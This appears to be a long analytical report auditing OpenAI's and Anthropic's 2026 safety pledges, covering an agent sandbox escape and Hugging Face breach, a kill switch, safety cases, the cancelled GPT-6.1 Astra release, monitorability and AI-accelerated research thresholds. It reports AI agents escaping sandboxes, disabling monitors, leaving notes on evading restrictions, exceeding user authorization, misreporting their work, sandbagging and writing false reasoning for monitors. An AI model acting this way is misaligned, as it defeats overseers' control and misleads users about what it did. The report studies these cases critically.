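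This deals well with the automatic stop that failed in September, because stopping a job no longer depends on each research project's code. It does less about the two-and-a-half-hour delay, because the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives an instruction to stop and don't include the time people spend deciding whether to give one. The monitoring system can also give the instruction, which would avoid that delay if OpenAI trusts it to act without a person. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or responded to a false alarm.

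### A replay of the July breach

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity of the July agents, Business Today reported. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken as long to act as they did in September, they would have had more than a day left before the breach.

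This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of the July breach, and its engineers knew in detail what the agents had done. A detector built with that knowledge should catch the same behavior again. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had tested the system on incidents its designers had never seen.

Agents in a recording also cannot react to being watched. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier OpenAI tests and that one agent had left notes on how to get around internal restrictions. A live agent might hide its reasoning or try to disable the new monitors if it noticed them.

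Finally, a replay tests whether the system raises an alert, but not whether staff respond to it. Reuters reported that OpenAI often runs many tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. An alert that stands out in a replay might reach staff among dozens of false ones on a working day. In May, an internal team noticed that models had reached the internet, but that did not prevent the breach in July.

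The September incident was a better test, because nobody had prepared the system for that escape. It supports OpenAI's claim that its monitors can detect new problems quickly. But an early alert may not be enough, because a fast agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. The agents in July did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its commercial safeguards would have prevented the breach, because that claim also rests on tests the company ran when it already knew the details of the incident.

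### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed safety cases for RL training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deployment, but the idea of applying one before deployment predates OpenAI's proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training as part of development.

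A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company", and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. For example, the safety case for the run in OpenAI's September 20 report assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but other cases OpenAI found suggest that the monitoring was not fully reliable.

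Because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could identify which one had failed. The method's main weakness is that writing an assumption down does not make it true. The argument also depended on someone stopping the run soon after an alert, which took two and a half hours. OpenAI's published summary of the safety case does not mention this step.

OpenAI admits that rigorous safety cases are still an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Training adds to the difficulty because it is meant to change the model, so evidence from the start of a run may no longer apply at the end. An engineer who tests an aircraft part, by contrast, can expect it to behave the same way next month.

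The September guidelines, which The Indian Express summarized, cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI recommends, among other things, that developers:

- check training tasks with both AI agents and people, so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating;
- track whether models recognize that they are in a test, and set levels at which this blocks further work;
- prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring of it;
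- use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch;
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter;
- set up alerts that call a person on duty and automatically pause the run.

The last item closely matches what went wrong eight days earlier. Most of the others describe how a developer should gather evidence but do not specify how strong it must be before a run may continue.

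By November OpenAI had turned part of the aspiration into a rule. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs*. This is a real change because a missing document can now block a job. But OpenAI uses "safety case" both for the rigorous argument it hopes to produce one day and for the documents its staff approve now, so an outsider who hears that a run had an approved safety case can't tell which is meant.

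### Reviews between the stages

On November 18 OpenAI fitted these measures into its three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model gets more freedom at each stage, so the safety review before each move has to establish whether OpenAI can trust the model with more access.

In research, OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. It isolates the model within a restricted sandbox and a virtual machine, and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out, or to contact agents that OpenAI wants to keep separate from them. After the July breach, Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew that such tests belonged in an environment completely cut off from the internet. OpenAI has in effect accepted his advice, though the September training environment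 was also supposed to be offline.

Internal deployment carries different risks because employees want the model to do useful work and can give it access to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal systems. According to IT之家, OpenAI watches at this stage for attempts to get around restrictions or leak data. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. According to a separate OpenAI policy statement, the company also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it more broadly.

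The reviews rely on tests to predict how a model will behave with more access. Those predictions are uncertain if the model can detect that it is being tested, which is why the September guidelines call for developers to track whether it can. Monitoring after each move is a sensible backup, but by then the model already has the access that the review was supposed to justify.

In the policy statement, OpenAI also pledged to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The two pauses show that it is willing to do this after an incident. Stopping before an incident is harder, because the evidence is weaker and the work is going well.

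### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have examined the July breach far more closely than the safeguards that followed it. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, so the public has an account of the damage that does not depend on OpenAI.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, published reports on the breach on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said the agents wanted the solutions to their test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored.

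These reports provide no check on what OpenAI did later, because they came out before the September incident and before the company reported its replay of the July records or described its staged reviews. The times of the September alert, the length of both pauses and the number of runs under monitoring come from OpenAI alone. The embedded assessors it announced in November might be able to confirm some of these details if they get access to the records.

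### Findings on OpenAI's pledges

OpenAI says it met its target for raising an alert on September 20. There is no way to check whether it generally meets the target, and the cases its monitors underrated give reason to doubt that it does.

OpenAI appears to have broken its pledge to pause an activity within 30 minutes if staff could not clear the alert. A model in training had reached the internet, which OpenAI's safety case assumed could not happen, and the run continued for hours. OpenAI could reply that the pledge covers only highest-priority alerts, and it has not made clear whether this alert was one. But if the monitoring system gave a real escape a lower priority, the monitoring failed, because the pledge depends on it to rank alerts correctly.

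OpenAI pledged to hold its largest RL run until it had checked its safeguards. This pledge *cannot be checked*. OpenAI says it held the run, but outsiders do not know what evidence persuaded it to restart. The wider monitoring and the conditions for ending the second pause also cannot be checked. OpenAI described the repairs it made after September 20 but did not state a standard for the extra red-teaming, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did enough.

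Safety cases and staged reviews are also rated *cannot be checked*. OpenAI has made both part of its process, but its own staff approve the safety cases and decide whether a model may advance.

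## A release canceled over unauthorized actions: GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, during its second training pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the model went beyond what users had authorized and did not always report its work honestly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different model had reached the internet on September 20.

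OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6.1 Astra might take unauthorized actions while working for an honest user, whereas Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview because malicious users might misuse it.

### What the model did wrong

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also criticized how the model reported its work to users.

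Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on an interview Jain gave The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and in some cases tried to use outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also showed more deceptive behavior than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

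These faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the agent overstepped, and so may never undo the damage or take away its access.

### Persistence and permission

Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. It was also better at finishing demanding tasks without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays The Wall Street Journal.

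Suppose a user asks an agent to compile last quarter's sales figures, and the company's database rejects the agent's login. A lazy agent stops there, without checking whether the figures are also in a folder the user has shared with it. An overreaching agent searches the company's files, finds a colleague's password and logs in with it. A good agent checks the shared folder and, if the figures aren't there, asks the user for access.

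The good agent and the overreaching one both keep trying after the database rejects them. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can therefore encourage both kinds of persistence, unless it also teaches the model which routes are off-limits. If the developer penalizes overreach too broadly, the model may also stop looking for permitted routes.

The trade-off explains the dishonest reporting less well. An agent can work hard on a task and still tell the user how it got the figures. Training may discourage honesty if graders reward a report of success more than an admission of failure, but that is a problem with the grading. OpenAI said it would investigate why the model had become worse, so it apparently did not regard the trade-off as a full explanation.

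Clearer instructions can also reduce overreach. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra, which was already released, would attack targets outside its assignment in simulated hacking tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model completed an unauthorized attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when researchers told the model that anything they had not listed was out of scope. But the model's reasoning showed that it had often recognized the limits before crossing them, so unclear instructions were only part of the problem.

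### A bar without a number

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and a developer can still release a model that crosses one by adding enough protection. Jain objected to how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, and a model can become more capable without behaving worse.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers behavior indirectly by requiring safeguards against misalignment. A model with Astra's hacking ability that stayed within its limits less reliably would have weaker safeguards of this kind. OpenAI could have defended the cancellation on these grounds, but Jain instead referred to an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models that reach users. OpenAI had not published a numerical threshold, such as the share of tests in which a model may exceed its scope.

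A good argument for judging behavior directly is that a model can delete a customer's files or spend money without permission while posing no new danger in any area that OpenAI's thresholds cover. But if the developer does not publish its criteria, it can reject one model and approve the next without anyone knowing whether it held both to the same standard.

The UK institute's results give a rough idea of what OpenAI's bar allows. GPT-6 Astra did not always stay in scope in the institute's tests, but OpenAI released it, so the bar cannot require a model to stay in scope under all conditions. The model did much better on OpenAI's own decoy test, where it never attacked a nearby system. A bar based on one of these tests could therefore be far stricter than a bar based on the other.

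Another possibility is that OpenAI mainly compares each model with the one before. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, so it would have failed such a comparison. The comparison would be a reasonable minimum standard, but it would not show that the older model was safe enough.

### The successor in November

OpenAI does not appear to have published the standard it applied to GPT-6.1 Astra or the full test results. Its *Safety* page lists nine posts from October 7 to November 9, none of them about the canceled model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, and never released a repaired version under the GPT-6.1 name. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) linked the gap to OpenAI's effort to establish stronger safeguards.

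OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", a name that suggests dishonesty about obstacles. In a summary of its results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work.

This is close to one of the reasons OpenAI gave for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. In the sales example, an agent with this fault might deliver the figures without mentioning that the database had rejected its login. The released successor was therefore worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one kind of honest reporting.

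That does not prove OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra may have done much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, and failing to mention an obstacle can be less serious than lying about an action. OpenAI could show whether it lowered the standard by publishing all three models' results on the same tests. If its rule was that a new model must be at least as honest as the last in every respect, GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet it.

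thezvi argues that even equal scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had. This supports his concern, though it does not reveal how much the model's scores would fall if it never suspected a test.

### What the cancellation left in place

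After OpenAI canceled the public release, Digital Trends reported that the company would keep refining the model and might use the work in later versions of GPT-6. This is sensible if further training can correct the behavior. It also means that the abilities OpenAI declined to release in September could reach the public in another product.

The decision also did not extend to the rest of the 6.1 series. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at almost the same time, and in late October it published safety documentation for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Giving up its planned flagship launch the day before its annual developer conference was a real sacrifice, but the company still had new models to offer customers.

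OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and temporarily paused training, but it did not announce a ban on using the model internally. Jain said OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but that the bar is especially high for models it ships to users, according to a BBC report carried by KBC. A lower bar for internal use is defensible if staff supervise the model closely, but they may also give it access to source code and company systems, where unauthorized actions could be especially harmful.

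Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called the cancellation a welcome sign that OpenAI took safety seriously. But he argued that independent, government-approved regulators should also verify safety.

### Why monitorability matters

Safety tests predict how a model will behave after release only if it behaves the same way outside tests. Its written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help researchers judge whether it does. Suppose an agent in a test finds a colleague's password and doesn't use it. This is reassuring if the agent wrote that it had no permission to use the password. But if it wrote that the password was probably part of a test, its good behavior reveals little about what it would do after release.

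OpenAI has acknowledged that this kind of evidence is getting weaker. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra, the company said the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) without being detected. It could also sometimes get past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

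OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary text, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The results therefore show that the model can hide misconduct, but not that it does so without being told to.

But as that ability grows, it becomes harder to find out what a model does on its own initiative. OpenAI wrote in the system card that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", the AI publication Transformer reported. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already deliberately doing badly at safety-related tasks it disliked. His job makes this suspicion worth taking seriously, but it is not a test result.

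When a model becomes harder to monitor, passing a test is less reassuring, but failing one is still a strong reason for concern. OpenAI had good reason to act on what it saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that misbehaves when observed may also misbehave when unobserved. Finding few problems is a weaker basis for approving a model. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-6 Astra in a September 9 addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in all settings.

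GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. thezvi criticized OpenAI for apparently having no plan to fix the problem, but accepted that monitors could still catch some sabotage for now by watching a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI has said it is investigating other methods, including ones that examine a model's internal activity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged at the September launch that current methods might not be enough for more intelligent models (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

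On November 30 OpenAI proposed making monitorability the first test that developers must pass before crossing an initial capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму*. Such a rule would address the problem directly, but less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor in some tests, so the rule's effect would depend largely on how much monitorability it required.

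### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that better tests and more training will be enough. Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release some internal models. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

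The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy monitors. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Because there are more than two dozen sources, the concern probably does not come from just a few disgruntled people. But the number of sources does not show how many employees share the concern, and outsiders cannot examine the tests the sources described. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, so the headline's phrase "too powerful to ever release" overstates how much insiders agreed. OpenAI's published findings support the concern about monitoring, but not the stronger claim that nobody can make these models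 safe.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and mentioned its delay to pre-training.

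Anthropic is right, and the Hugging Face breach illustrates its point, since one of the models involved was unreleased. Keeping the strongest models internal would protect the public from people who misuse them, but those models could still act without authorization. It would also leave outsiders with less to examine, because many safety pledges and much of the published testing are tied to public release.

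### Whether OpenAI applied its bar

OpenAI's pledge to hold models to an extremely high bar before release cannot be checked, because OpenAI has not published the standard it uses. The cancellation is good evidence that concern about a model's behavior can stop a valuable launch, but it does not establish that GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard.

To confirm that the company applied its standard consistently, outsiders would need to know which tests it used and what failure rates it accepted. They would also need results for all three Astra models under the same conditions, including how often each model recognized that it was being tested. The embedded assessors might supply some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, will get access to some unreleased models and to records of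 behavior that OpenAI flagged. It is unclear whether those models include GPT-6.1 Astra.

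## AI that speeds up AI research: thresholds and waiting periods

Developers use their own models to write training code and to suggest and run experiments for the next models, so even a model that is never released can affect what the public gets later. If a better model speeds up this work, its successor arrives sooner and may speed up the work again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI designs and builds its successors without human involvement.

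Safety testing may not speed up as much. The laboratory trial with novices described earlier took eight weeks, and faster coding by AI does not help people learn to grow cells any faster. A developer that produced a new generation every four weeks would finish two during that trial. AI can help with safety work too, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects it to. But in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, he doubts that progress on alignment and monitoring will be fast enough to make the full potential speed-up safe.

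### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's framework sets its High threshold at the point where a model's impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI intends High as an early warning. It reasons that it will need large investments in safety research and security by the time it reaches Critical, so it should have made significant progress on them by High.

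A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI defines this as either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a model that produces a generation of improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at the faster pace. If that is one fifth of the 2024 time, the same step took 20 weeks in 2024. A company working at the faster pace would complete 13 generations in a year instead of 2.6.

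OpenAI acknowledges that the speed test is a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations of models before the pace had lasted long enough to meet the test. The research-scientist test could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI does not specify how it would establish that an agent is superhuman.

OpenAI's duties also differ greatly between the two thresholds. At High, the only safeguard it lists specifically for self-improvement is security controls that meet its High standard. At Critical, the halt clause applies, as it does for hacking.

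### Whether OpenAI has reached High

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

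Job titles are a poor guide to whether an AI "intern" is less capable than an AI "mid-career engineer". A system that can do several days of work saves a researcher a lot of time even if it needs supervision, and one researcher can run many copies at once. But OpenAI defines High by the effect on every researcher, so a system that helps some teams greatly and others little might not qualify.

Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's pre-training in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. He says, though, that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. Together with the intern, this evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI has reached High, but it is far from enough to establish a fivefold acceleration.

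Classifying a model as High is a formal decision under the framework, separate from announcing an intern. OpenAI has treated models as High for biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and that classification already requires the same security controls as High for self-improvement. If OpenAI also classified a model as High for self-improvement, the public would learn how far automation had gone, but OpenAI would take on few new obligations.

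The next threshold matters more, and OpenAI is working toward something close to it. The company says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such a system need not be superhuman, but if it were, the halt clause would apply. March 2028 is therefore also a rough deadline for writing the Critical standard.

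### Anthropic's test and its August answer

Anthropic set its threshold at a lower speed, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI, so that the company makes two years of progress in one. In OpenAI's example, that would shorten a 20-week generation to ten weeks, compared with four weeks at OpenAI's Critical threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this point, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

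In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

But in its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, because progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". A company can hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI without doubling its speed if those tasks weren't limiting its progress, or if experiments still have to wait for computing power.

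Other measures have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output need not have risen eightfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on a researcher's total output, and every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled it. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

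Staff estimates are higher still. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

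### What METR found inside Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticized the size, wording and framing of a staff survey, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

Anthropic then let METR look much more closely. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied internal test scores, training and computing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval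 from 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

These estimates are close to Anthropic's threshold, and whether they meet it depends on how one counts. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. Neither number is precise enough to rely on heavily. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

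The answer also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. An outsider who can test only public models would miss much of the speed-up.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which tends to produce a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that was public.

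METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so messier work may have sped up less, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with competitors' models than with its own earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it tuned its models less closely to the tests. The result held up when METR changed the statistical method, the choice of tests and the set of models.

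The larger problem is that Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing those details could worsen the race that METR was measuring. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, which was itself based on what Anthropic chose to provide.

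METR also examined the August risk report and a private version of it. From Anthropic's private numbers, METR calculated a figure of 1.97, which is technically less than 2. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's August finding is now out of date. Rodriguez reports that the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had now crossed the threshold, given its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications.

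METR's report includes no comparable outside measurement of OpenAI. OpenAI assesses its AI intern itself, as Anthropic does with the share of work that Claude leads. The best outside check so far began with an invitation from the company being checked.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits tied to perplexity. Before a model sees the next token in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came. If the model gave the correct tokens in a text of n tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

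log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of roughly 50%.

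He prefers this measure partly because it works regardless of how much of the research AI does. He worries especially about AI finding better pre-training methods, because in mathematics models suddenly started solving problems that people had worked on for years. He thinks a similar run of discoveries in pre-training is conceivable as early as 2027.

Under his proposal, developers would commit not to pass a certain level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He suggests a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning as one milestone. This approach has a clear advantage over a threshold based on danger, because a developer can track perplexity during pre-training and does not have to guess which new abilities will appear.

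Perplexity misses a great deal, including the gains from step-by-step reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as about equally advanced.

Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 1.00, although neither predicts the passage better. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character instead of per token, but they would still need a shared test text that was not in any model's training data.

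A third problem is that nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach. Some text is unpredictable even for an ideal model, so progress will appear to slow near that minimum while small improvements bring larger gains in ability. A limit set slightly too low could then allow a very large gain. Google DeepMind researchers have also warned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

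Pachocki discusses most of these problems and calls for other measurements alongside perplexity. His proposal is far from a pledge, because he named no first limit and no date. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that comparable scores from other laboratories are not available. OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy to publish its own scores, which is a reason to take the proposal seriously.

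### A 14-day wait before a model helps to build the next

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct way to slow the loop. For 60 to 90 days, developers could not let a new frontier model with significantly greater abilities contribute to research on making later models more capable. He wants this to be part of a law, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough if even one developer ignores them.

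Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capability, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. During the wait, staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The company describes the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. In the same essay, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next pre-training run.

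Amodei argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI's four-week example gives an idea of how much the length of the delay matters, assuming each generation takes four weeks to build and all work on the next one stops during the wait.

| Wait | Time per generation | Speed compared with 2024 |
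|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 5 times |
| 14 days | 6 weeks | 3.3 times |
| 60 days | 12.6 weeks | 1.6 times |
| 90 days | 16.9 weeks | 1.2 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working. A 14-day wait would still allow considerable acceleration, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would prevent most of it. The three unreleased models that METR studied finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A 60-day wait would have kept the July model out of capabilities research until at least the end of August, so it would have missed much of the work on the next model.

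Anthropic's terms also let the company decide which models advance the frontier and when training has ended. The end of training may be hard to identify if the company keeps improving a model after the main run. The company also has to separate safety work from capabilities research, though a tool that finds faults in training data, for example, may make the next model both safer and more capable.

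Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic observes the wait. The release date does not help, because the wait applies to internal use, which may begin months before release. To check, an outsider would need the date training ended and records of which teams and projects used the model over the next 14 days. They would also have to read a sample of the work labeled as safety research and interview the people who did it.

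Such records are technically feasible. A system like OpenAI's Control Room could block capabilities projects for 14 days and log any attempt to use the model. Embedded evaluators could then inspect the log.

### Findings on the thresholds and the wait

OpenAI's duty to have High-level security for a model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement *cannot be checked*. Public evidence does not establish whether a model has reached that threshold, and OpenAI keeps the evidence about its security private. Its duty to halt at the Critical threshold also cannot be checked, because no public evidence shows that AI has made OpenAI's research five times as fast.

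Whether Anthropic had crossed its line by August is *disputed*. The company's figure was just under 2, but METR thought the public account understated the acceleration. Anthropic now accepts that it has crossed the line, which makes the security and monitoring it planned to have by that point more pressing. Whether these are in place *cannot be checked*. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, but at least part of the work was unfinished on November 30, when it was still planning to move more of its research into such environments.

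The 14-day wait *cannot be checked* either, because Anthropic has published no usage records that would show whether it waited. We make no finding on Pachocki's perplexity limit because no developer has yet promised to stop at a particular score.

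## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's 14-day wait is modest compared with the commitment in its first safety framework, in September 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists eight revisions since then, and the promise to pause remained through the first three.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

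Anthropic had held back a model before it had a policy about doing so. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and delayed its release to do more internal testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei said he suspected that waiting had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The race he had hoped to avoid began anyway, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

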